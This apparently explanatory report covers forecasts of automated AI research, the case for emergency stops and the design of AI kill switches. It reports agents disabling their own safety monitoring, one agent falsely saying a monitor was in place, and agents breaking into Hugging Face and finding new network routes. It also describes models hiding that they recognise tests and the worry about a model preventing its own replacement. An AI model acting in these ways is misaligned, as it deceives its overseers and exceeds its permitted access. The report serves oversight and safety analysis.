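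| What kind of experiments do researchers need? | Small ones, or ones that get cheaper as software improves | Ones that grow with the largest models |
| What work is left for people? | Long tasks that agents will soon manage | Judgement that agents are slow to learn |
| How short can a generation become? | Days or less | Weeks or months |
| Does the number of chips grow? | Yes, and AI helps to produce them | No, or only slowly |

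In Tadepalli's simulation, the rate of efficiency progress mattered most to whether an explosion occurs. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Both conditions for acceleration held in 85% of the cases where efficiency progress was in the fastest fifth, and in none where it was in the slowest fifth.

That ranking leaves out compute for experiments because Tadepalli's model doesn't include it, but it may matter just as much. Ho and Whitfill divide r by three to account for compute, which brings every central estimate in the table of returns below 1. Someone can therefore accept the highest estimate for language models and still expect progress to slow, or accept a much lower one and expect progress to accelerate because experiments will get cheaper.

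Progress could still be fast if r is below 1. In Davidson and Houlden's model, its pace also depends on how much faster research becomes when full automation begins, and on how far software is from its limits. Forethought gives an example in which automation initially cuts the doubling time of software efficiency to one month and r is 0.7. The following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times more efficient in less than a year. With the same start and an r of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

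## When do forecasters expect AI research to be fully automated?

Forecasters with the earliest recent predictions expect AI systems to be able to do all AI research in 2027. Others expect this in the 2030s or around 2040. They partly disagree, but much of the difference arises because they are predicting different events.

### Which event?

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, uses a series of milestones in its forecasts. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People could still choose every experiment at this stage. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when this milestone would be reached, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a harder one, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in *Q3.5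 Timelines Update*. A company that had it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is slightly more than full automation requires, because an AI system might develop a successor alone but take longer than the best people would.

Jack Clark's May 2026 forecast in *Automating AI Research* comes closest to full automation. It describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". OpenAI's planned "automated AI researcher" would do less. Fortune reports that it could set its own research questions, but OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts slightly less than full automation.

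The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers soon. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a probability for an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI with even broader abilities, enough to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

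| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August | AI can replace human coders | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Model, adjusted by each author |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers alone beat the best people without AI | Likely in 2027 | Model and simple extrapolations |
| OpenAI | Automated researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | Company target |
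| Clark | AI can build its successor alone | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Trends in public benchmarks |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Judgement, influenced by progress in mathematics |
| METR | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | Model with eight parameters |
| Erdil | Explosion yields AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 | Judgement, given in a debate |
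| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Judgement, given in a debate |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats strong professionals in every desk job | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | Survey in April and May 2026 |

Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% could both be right. If there is a 60% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, and a one-in-three chance that it then quickly leads to the kind of explosion Erdil describes, the chance of that explosion is 20%. But Erdil's date of 2040 conflicts with Clark's forecast, unless "full automation" covers far more than AI research.

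The survey's dates are late partly because the milestone requires AI to beat professionals in every occupation, so the hardest one determines the date. The dates also assume that the milestone comes this century, and the medians would be later otherwise. However, the panel answered before METR's study of Anthropic and this autumn's advances in mathematics.

### OpenAI's two targets

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

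OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". Under its definition, people specify the intern's tasks and direct its work, though some of those tasks would take a skilled person days. Meeting the target on time is some evidence that OpenAI can predict its own progress, but OpenAI chose the definition and judged the result. The definition also leaves people to decide what to research, which is the hardest part of the next target.

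OpenAI hasn't published how likely it thinks it is to meet its March 2028 target, and it says it would slow or stop development of systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures model estimates how capable an AI has to be to replace human coders, then simulates how growing automation changes the speed of further progress. In August its authors preferred to estimate the first part from the coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies write software with AI than without it. A simplified version of their method is:

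months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's coding speed-up, U is the speed-up at which AI could replace the coders, and d is the number of months the gain takes to double. The formula subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help. Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the earliest dates, used a speed-up of 2 today, 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. This gives 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

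Small changes to these inputs change the date a lot. If today's speed-up were 1.2, the higher of the two estimates from METR's second trial, the date would be May 2029. If the gain took ten months to double, the date would be early 2030. The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People overestimate such gains, though a constant bias would affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimated speed-up. A bigger problem is that the two survey figures aren't directly comparable, because 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey.

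The AI Futures Project also based forecasts on time horizons and company revenue. For revenue, they extrapolated a trend in which the leading company's annual revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, then guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people guessed the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

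Three months later, METR's study of Anthropic changed the forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in these the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, such as continuing the trend in Anthropic's ratings of how automated its tasks are, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

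METR's study supports the direction of this change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But keeping the simulated futures that match an unexpected result only helps if the model is otherwise sound, and its developers hadn't worked out why it had been wrong. In the typical future they kept, AI already chose research directions as well as a median researcher in September 2026. The evidence that AI can do this is mixed. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cites, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, but on tasks with checkable answers. An earlier Claude model did badly in the shadow evaluations, where the tasks had no such answers.

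The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Someone who expects governments or companies to do so should expect later dates, even if the model is right.

### From longer tasks to full automation

Many forecasts rely partly on METR's time horizons, which have grown more steadily than most other measures. To turn them into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is enough. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he required for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

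Suppose that the best model now has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 10 hours. The 80% horizon would have to double 7.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table counts from November 2026 and shows how much the date depends on the remaining assumptions.

| Assumption | When the 80% horizon is long enough |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 3.6 months | Early 2029 |
| The first takes 3.6 months, and each later one 10% less than the last | Mid-2028 |
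| The first takes 3.6 months, and each later one 10% more than the last | Early 2030 |
| Doublings return to their average since 2019, about 6.5 months | Around the end of 2030 |
| Each takes 3.6 months, but coders' work requires a three-year horizon | Autumn 2029 |

The AI Futures model is even more sensitive. METR found that changing one of its 33 parameters, which controls whether doublings get shorter, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This is one reason the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to the coding speed-up. Another is that it doesn't know whether any finite horizon would be long enough. Kokotajlo argues that a finite horizon might be enough if AI improves so quickly that its horizon stays ahead of the tasks it needs to do. Eli Lifland, a co-author, didn't fully understand this argument and, according to the AI Futures Project, attributed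 much of their disagreement to "vibes".

A model also has very different horizons on different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked programming tasks than on METR's tasks, and only a half to a third as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. If these ratios still hold, a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks could do some programming tasks that take people five months, but its horizon on typical company tasks would be only 13 to 20 hours.

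Even with an Automated Coder, people might still have to make the decisions that agents handled badly in the shadow evaluations. Clark argues, as Anthropic does, that AI research is mostly routine, so even an uncreative AI could advance the field, though more slowly. But in PostTrainBench, a test Clark cites in which agents improve small language models, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April, while the versions that human experts had trained scored 51%.

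Clark also wrote in May that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas. That caveat is already dated, at least in mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Patel had already cited the pace of progress in mathematics as a major reason for expecting automated research soon. But mathematicians can check a proof, while a research team may not know for months whether it chose the right experiment. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI can have original ideas than that it can judge which ideas are worth a company's computing power.

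### How earlier forecasts have fared

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It describes AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, one of them suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

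Progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that it was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves estimated that AI had helped with research only 17% as much as they had predicted. One of them pointed out in reply that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

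In November, the same group concluded from METR's study that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. This measure had been the furthest behind in February, and the shift probably reflects the difficulty of estimating it as much as any change in AI.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. While writing the scenario, Kokotajlo moved the median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder alone was late 2029. In April it moved to mid-2028, and in August to November 2027. Lifland's median for the same milestone was still January 2030 in August, but by November Lifland expected the harder Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

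Forecasts of measurable abilities have recently been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes a January prediction that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by early March, and GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week by November. Cotra then thought 100 hours by the end of the year was plausible, which now looks slightly too high.

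Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. AI would reach that level only a month or two later if it continued at the current pace from the starting point used in the table above. The post also argued that full automation was unlikely to follow immediately, and nothing since has tested that claim.

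### Forecasters who work for AI companies

Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and investors may value a company more highly if they think it is about to automate research. When Anthropic went public in November, its seven founders together cashed out nearly $2 billion, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by AI Forecast Ledger. In the week of Clark's forecast, Anthropic published a research agenda that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called partly "a positioning play". Clark told Axios that the aim was to "tell the whole story", including the risks.

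A common reply is that employees see unreleased systems and internal data, which is a good reason to listen to them. METR's study shows why, since outside forecasters moved their dates forward once METR had seen inside Anthropic. But this access gives little support to Clark's forecast, which Clark says is based mainly on public information. Inside knowledge is also hard to evaluate. Outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind METR's study, and even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw it remained very uncertain about what some of it meant.

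The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to company researchers' predictions. It argues that if nobody at these companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least some evidence for it. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called unlikely.

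Outside forecasters can also have a stake in the dates they predict. The AI Futures Project called for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown in its November post, and early dates strengthen the case for one.

### Why experts may keep disagreeing

At the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things.

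They often talked past each other because they imagined automation differently. Some thought that AI's help would compound, making research 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. But AI could take over more of the work while improvements became so hard to find that progress didn't speed up, or a few tasks that AI can't do could hold back everything else. In the "expanding pie" view, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

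Each group could also explain away the other's evidence. When participants who expected slow progress pointed out that models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard, their opponents could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. Sceptics, in turn, could argue that the share of tasks AI can do was growing because companies had started with the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and that rapid progress on those would only mean reaching the next obstacle sooner.

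Better tests might help, but the most useful ones are the hardest to build. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks in levels, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. The shadow evaluations and the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November are early attempts to fill this gap. The workshop report suggests measuring how long AI takes to move from one level to the next, because clear evidence from the top levels may not appear until shortly before full automation.

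## Why might automated research call for an emergency stop?

AI agents may come to do research faster than people can supervise it, and a company might then have to stop them before anyone understands what has gone wrong. The argument for preparing an emergency stop has five steps:

1. AI agents may produce research faster than people can check it.
2. Faults in a model may pass to the successors it helps build, and grow.
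3. The most capable systems run inside companies first, where outsiders can't see trouble.
4. Some harms would come too fast for a response improvised on the day.
5. So companies should have a means of stopping their systems, and test it, before they need it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shares much of the concern behind these steps. *An Alien Mind* (2026), his essay on the subject, concluded that no lab had solved monitoring or alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until the industry has shared safety standards, and wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. Someone could accept this argument for slowing down without wanting a kill switch.

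### Agents can produce more than people can check

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated how much more AI agents could write than people could read. Ten thousand agents that each write a thousand tokens a second would produce almost a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would average about 86 million words a day. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's supply of AI chips, the ratio would reach about a million in four years.

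The same gap already exists on a smaller scale. OpenAI's agents recently ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. Even at 50 tokens a second, a twentieth of Lermen's rate, they would write about 8 million tokens per researcher each day. Someone who read for eight hours would finish 120,000 words. The real token count is probably lower, because agents spend some of their running time waiting for programs to finish.

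The head of a large laboratory doesn't need to read every colleague's notes because other people can notice trouble, but a company with thousands of agents would have to rely mostly on other AI systems to do so. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development, and agents still need help with many of their tasks. But an engineer who rescues a failing task learns about that failure, not about mistakes in the tasks that seemed to succeed. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process once its first results are right.

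Companies use AI systems as monitors. At OpenAI, they mainly read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which the company does have to supervise. Newer models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

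Monitoring can also fail because agents weaken it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two recent cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation". The company discovered both cases, so its oversight hadn't failed completely. But one agent had falsely told a user that the monitor was in place, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work.

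### A fault may pass to the next model

Suppose a model tends to report success when a task has only partly worked. Companies usually use AI systems to grade a new model's behaviour during training, so a grader with this fault could reward the same habit in its successor. The older model might also write the successor's training exercises, or the tests meant to catch the problem.

Whether the fault grows depends on how much of it people remove. Let g be the factor by which it becomes more common from one model to the next if nobody intervenes, and c the share that people find and correct. The fault grows if:

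g × (1 − c) > 1

If a fault doubles with each generation of models and people remove half of it each time, it stays the same. If they remove only a quarter, it grows by half with each generation, from 1% of tasks to 7.6% after five. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the first two steps of the argument are connected. When agents produce more than people can check, people remove a smaller share of each fault, and one that had been stable may start to grow.

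A model can also make its successor harder to supervise even if it has no harmful tendencies. Lermen suggests that an automated researcher looking for efficiency might choose a design that reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. The new model might work better, but nobody could read its chain of thought. IFP, an American think tank, warns that the situation might get worse if a company put a model with harmful tendencies fully in charge of developing more advanced ones.

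These are arguments about what could happen, not measurements, and some evidence points against them. OpenAI's researchers were using agents heavily by the time they finished GPT-6 Astra, yet Pachocki says it is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies also test each new model and can retrain it if they find a problem.

This reply depends on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview. In 29% of transcripts, tools that read the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised a test, but the model mentioned this in only about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed this recognition, misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, so test results can look better than ordinary behaviour.

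Inherited faults are probably the least certain part of the argument, but they could also have the worst outcome. A company can normally go back to an older model, retrain the new one or pause. Lermen fears that the company would lose all these options if a faulty model became capable enough to prevent its own replacement. An emergency stop would help only if the company used it before then.

### Trouble can start where outsiders can't see it

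Companies use new models in their own tests and research before releasing them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agents ran on unreleased models that outside researchers could not yet have studied in public use.

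Outsiders learned about the incident, but secrecy may still be a serious problem. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the technical findings that OpenAI and two independent research organisations published on 26 August, more than a month after the attack, and reports that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. Days later, evidence emerged that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

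IFP concluded that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on frontier AI, would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. The weakening of monitoring in October happened inside the company, and the public knows about it because OpenAI reported it.

Outsiders need a lot of information to understand an incident, even after a company admits it happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should find out, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

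Secrecy matters to emergency shutdown because outsiders can't ask a company to stop research they don't know about. In the first hours of an incident, the company's own staff may be the only people who can act. Secrecy is still a more direct argument for disclosure rules than for a kill switch.

### Some harms leave little time to improvise

A large training run can take months, so a company that finds a flaw in its training method has time to discuss what to do. But an agent that is breaking into other computers may do serious damage in minutes or hours. Pachocki warns that models are becoming superhuman at hacking and will be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure.

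Even a prepared response takes time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an hour can pass even if everyone meets the targets. Without preparation, staff would also have to find out what is running, who may stop it and what else would stop with it. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all the training runs and other work in which models used tools.

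Ordinary measures have so far been enough to control the known incidents. OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing some work and shutting down a service used for training, without needing a special switch. This is a good reason to think companies are not helpless today. But shutting down the service was itself an emergency shutdown, and it came after the agents had reached another company. The response is also weak evidence of how well the same measures would work against a more capable system that tried to keep running.

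Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, was more pessimistic. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning. This is a personal judgement that the record can't confirm or refute, because it includes only the incidents that somebody noticed.

Improvising can also lead governments to make bad decisions. IFP expects that if serious risks appeared, the public would demand action and politicians might respond with ill-considered policies. Its example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also remove computing power that people could use to solve other problems.

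### A switch or better monitoring?

OpenAI has since built a central system, described in its *Control Room*, that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Detection and review can take an hour. Halving that time would save half an hour, while making the halt instantaneous would save about half a minute.

For a company in this position, better monitoring is therefore more useful than a faster shutdown switch. But monitoring can't replace the switch, because an alarm does little good if staff have no reliable way to act on it. If agents' reasoning becomes harder to read, as Pachocki expects, both will become less useful, because staff will have weaker evidence for deciding whether to stop the agents. OpenAI's rule deals with this partly by making a pause the default when the team can't rule out a real problem.

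Another approach is to require evidence of safety before the work goes ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Unlike a switch, this doesn't depend on someone noticing trouble in time. But OpenAI acknowledges that such documents are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody designed. Developers therefore still need a way to stop models whose behaviour they can't fully predict.

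A company also has to test its method of stopping agents. If the stop command travels through systems that the agents have compromised, it may fail when staff need it. OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems break down, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes offline. A company can run an exercise to find out whether such a design works before an incident like the one in July.

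### Could automated research make AI safer?

If agents can do AI research, they can do safety research too. OpenAI gives this as one reason for building an automated researcher, and hopes such systems will help protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, in which agents did far better than two researchers, offers some support for this. Pachocki adds that safety methods have often depended on general progress. For example, companies could read a model's chain of thought only once they had models that reasoned in words.

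Lermen doubts that automation will help capabilities and safety research equally. An agent trying to improve a model at mathematics gets a score for every attempt, but there is no comparable score for honesty or for whether a model would accept correction in a new situation. Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation, since it had a clear score and the winning method still didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. AI systems that reliably supervise others would help, but building one is itself an unsolved safety problem.

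Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences. Kahn calls this circular because it makes more powerful AI the answer to powerful AI. It isn't quite circular, since the plan could work if the defences arrived before the attacks they had to stop, but nobody can promise that the defences will come first. After the July incident, OpenAI wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities. Three weeks later, it wrote that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", so by its own account it may not be able to meet that condition.

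The safety benefits of agents' research are a good reason to let it continue. But they do little to weaken the case for an emergency stop, because an agent working on a safety problem can still break into a computer it shouldn't access.

### Company warnings and their motives

When a company warns that its technology is dangerous, it also tells customers and investors that the technology is powerful. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) calls frontier companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

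Safety rules could also protect the companies that ask for them from competition. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. That cost rises with use, so a small developer would pay less than a large one. But a developer of any size would need engineers to build something like Control Room, so a rule that applied to everyone would favour companies that already have those engineers. IFP therefore advises against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

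These motives are a reason to check the companies' claims, but some of the argument doesn't depend on them. Anyone can repeat the calculation about reading speed, and independent investigators examined the July attack. Lermen also cites interviews with 25 leading researchers from industry and academia, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers could be wrong, but their answers show the concern isn't only marketing.

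In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP examined the letter and noted that it gave no specific justification for its claims. IFP found empirical support for the claim that automation is advancing quickly, but thought the case for serious risk rested more on qualitative arguments, which it couldn't rule out.

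### If acceleration turns out to be modest

Much of the argument would hold even if automation never made AI progress much faster. Agents can produce more work than people can check, whether or not that work leads to better models. Companies would still test their newest systems in private, and an agent could still attack a computer network within hours. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while people were still setting OpenAI's research priorities.

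Slower progress would mainly weaken the argument about inherited faults. If a year passed between models, researchers would have more time to find a problem in one before it helped build the next. Governments would also have longer to prepare for new abilities, so there would be less reason to fear dangerous advances every week.

There is still a strong case that any company running large numbers of capable agents should be able to stop them quickly and should practise doing so. IFP recommends early policies that impose little burden, or bring other benefits, even if the risks of automated research prove unlikely. A company's ability to stop its own agents fits that description because it would also help with ordinary software faults and stolen passwords. That case doesn't establish that a government should control the shutdown, or that a shutdown should extend to customers and other companies.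 Those measures could do much more harm if used by mistake, so they need a stronger justification than the speed of agents alone.

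## What would an AI kill switch turn off?

An AI kill switch could revoke an agent's passwords, cut its network connection, or shut down the model behind it, the data centre it runs in or the chips themselves. Stopping a system is technically easy for a company that knows where it is running and controls the machines, but there may be no way to stop every copy if other people are running them in many places.

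The word "switch" is therefore a little misleading. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026).

### Five places to cut

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) sorts these actions by "intervention level", the layer at which a shutdown acts. The analysis, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that each level has an owner with the technical means to act, and that this owner may not be the company that built the AI. The table applies the idea to five levels.

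| Level | What the switch cuts off | Who controls it | Narrow and broad uses | Incident it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and tools | Passwords, access tokens and software that the agent uses | The company running the agent, and the services it logs in to | One session, or all of a company's agents | An agent misuses access that its operator gave it |
| Access to the model | The model's answers | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | One customer, or every user in the world | A customer commits crimes with the model, or the model has a dangerous fault |
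| Network | Connections to other machines | Data centre operators and internet providers | One address, or many networks | An agent attacks systems elsewhere |
| Data centre | Machines or electricity | The operator, or the power company as a last resort | One machine, or the whole site | The company running the software can't or won't stop it |
| Chip | Computation | Whoever runs the machine, or whoever licenses the chip | One chip, or every chip that needs the same licence | Someone has stolen the chips or moved them out of reach |

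Switches for accounts and tools are already on sale. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. According to Axios, it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This works well if the operator knows about all of those credentials. But agents have already obtained and used accounts their operators didn't know about, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its power.

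A cut at this level failed at OpenAI in July 2026. Its agents had been misusing an internal service that supplied software packages. After the service broke down, the security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the rebuild to 8 July, and agents were back on the internet through the same service that day. The company had closed the routes it knew about, then restarted the evaluations with the same model, which found new routes.

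Cutting access to the model stops every agent that depends on it, whatever passwords those agents hold, but it can also affect far more people than anyone intended. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how US export controls, which restrict foreign access, made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so restricting some users meant cutting off all of them (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A company whose records don't distinguish two groups of users has to cut off both to block either one.

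A network cut leaves the machines running, which helps investigators who want to see what an agent was doing. But the agent can still damage anything it can reach inside the disconnected area. Colgan and colleagues warn that any missed path out of a data centre is a problem, and that blocking every path may involve many private companies.

Data centre operators can switch off a machine or a whole site. Cutting power from outside is much less reliable, because data centres have backup supplies. In two recent events, backup supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues put grid disconnection last on their list of responses because it is the most costly and least precise. Whether officials would have the legal authority to order it is a separate question.

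The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that if a criminal is using a commercial model, blocking the person's network address or access to the model may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader actions at once. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive action that would stop it, who can carry out that action, and how to reach them.

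### Chips that stop unless told to continue

Most switches need someone to send a stop command. That doesn't work if the chips are in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests requiring each chip to receive a regular signal to keep running. "Every minute, some message must come in," Nitzberg told Hall. If it doesn't, the chip stops. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a broken connection also stops the chip.

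*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a similar "operating licence" for AI chips. A security module on each chip would block the chip unless it had a current licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. One aim was to disable chips obtained in breach of export controls.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes in detail how such a chip could work:

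1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero, so it can't do any useful work.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority that grants licences.
3. If the authority approves, it signs that number with a secret key and returns the result.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops when none is left.

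The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence, since every request needs a new signature. Petrie would put thousands of independent copies of this circuit on each chip, each controlling a small but essential part of the chip's work. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. 10,000 copies would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

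The length of a licence determines how quickly the chip stops. If each licence covers three days of continuous work, a chip could run for up to three days after the authority stops renewing licences, or a day and a half on average. With Nitzberg's one-minute signal, it would stop almost at once, but so would every chip that lost its connection for a minute. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore communications after a network failure. That is quick enough to shut down a warehouse of stolen chips, but far too slow to stop an agent that is breaking into a hospital's computers.

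A licence also doesn't show what a chip is doing. An agent that misbehaves on a licensed chip will keep running until someone notices and refuses the next renewal.

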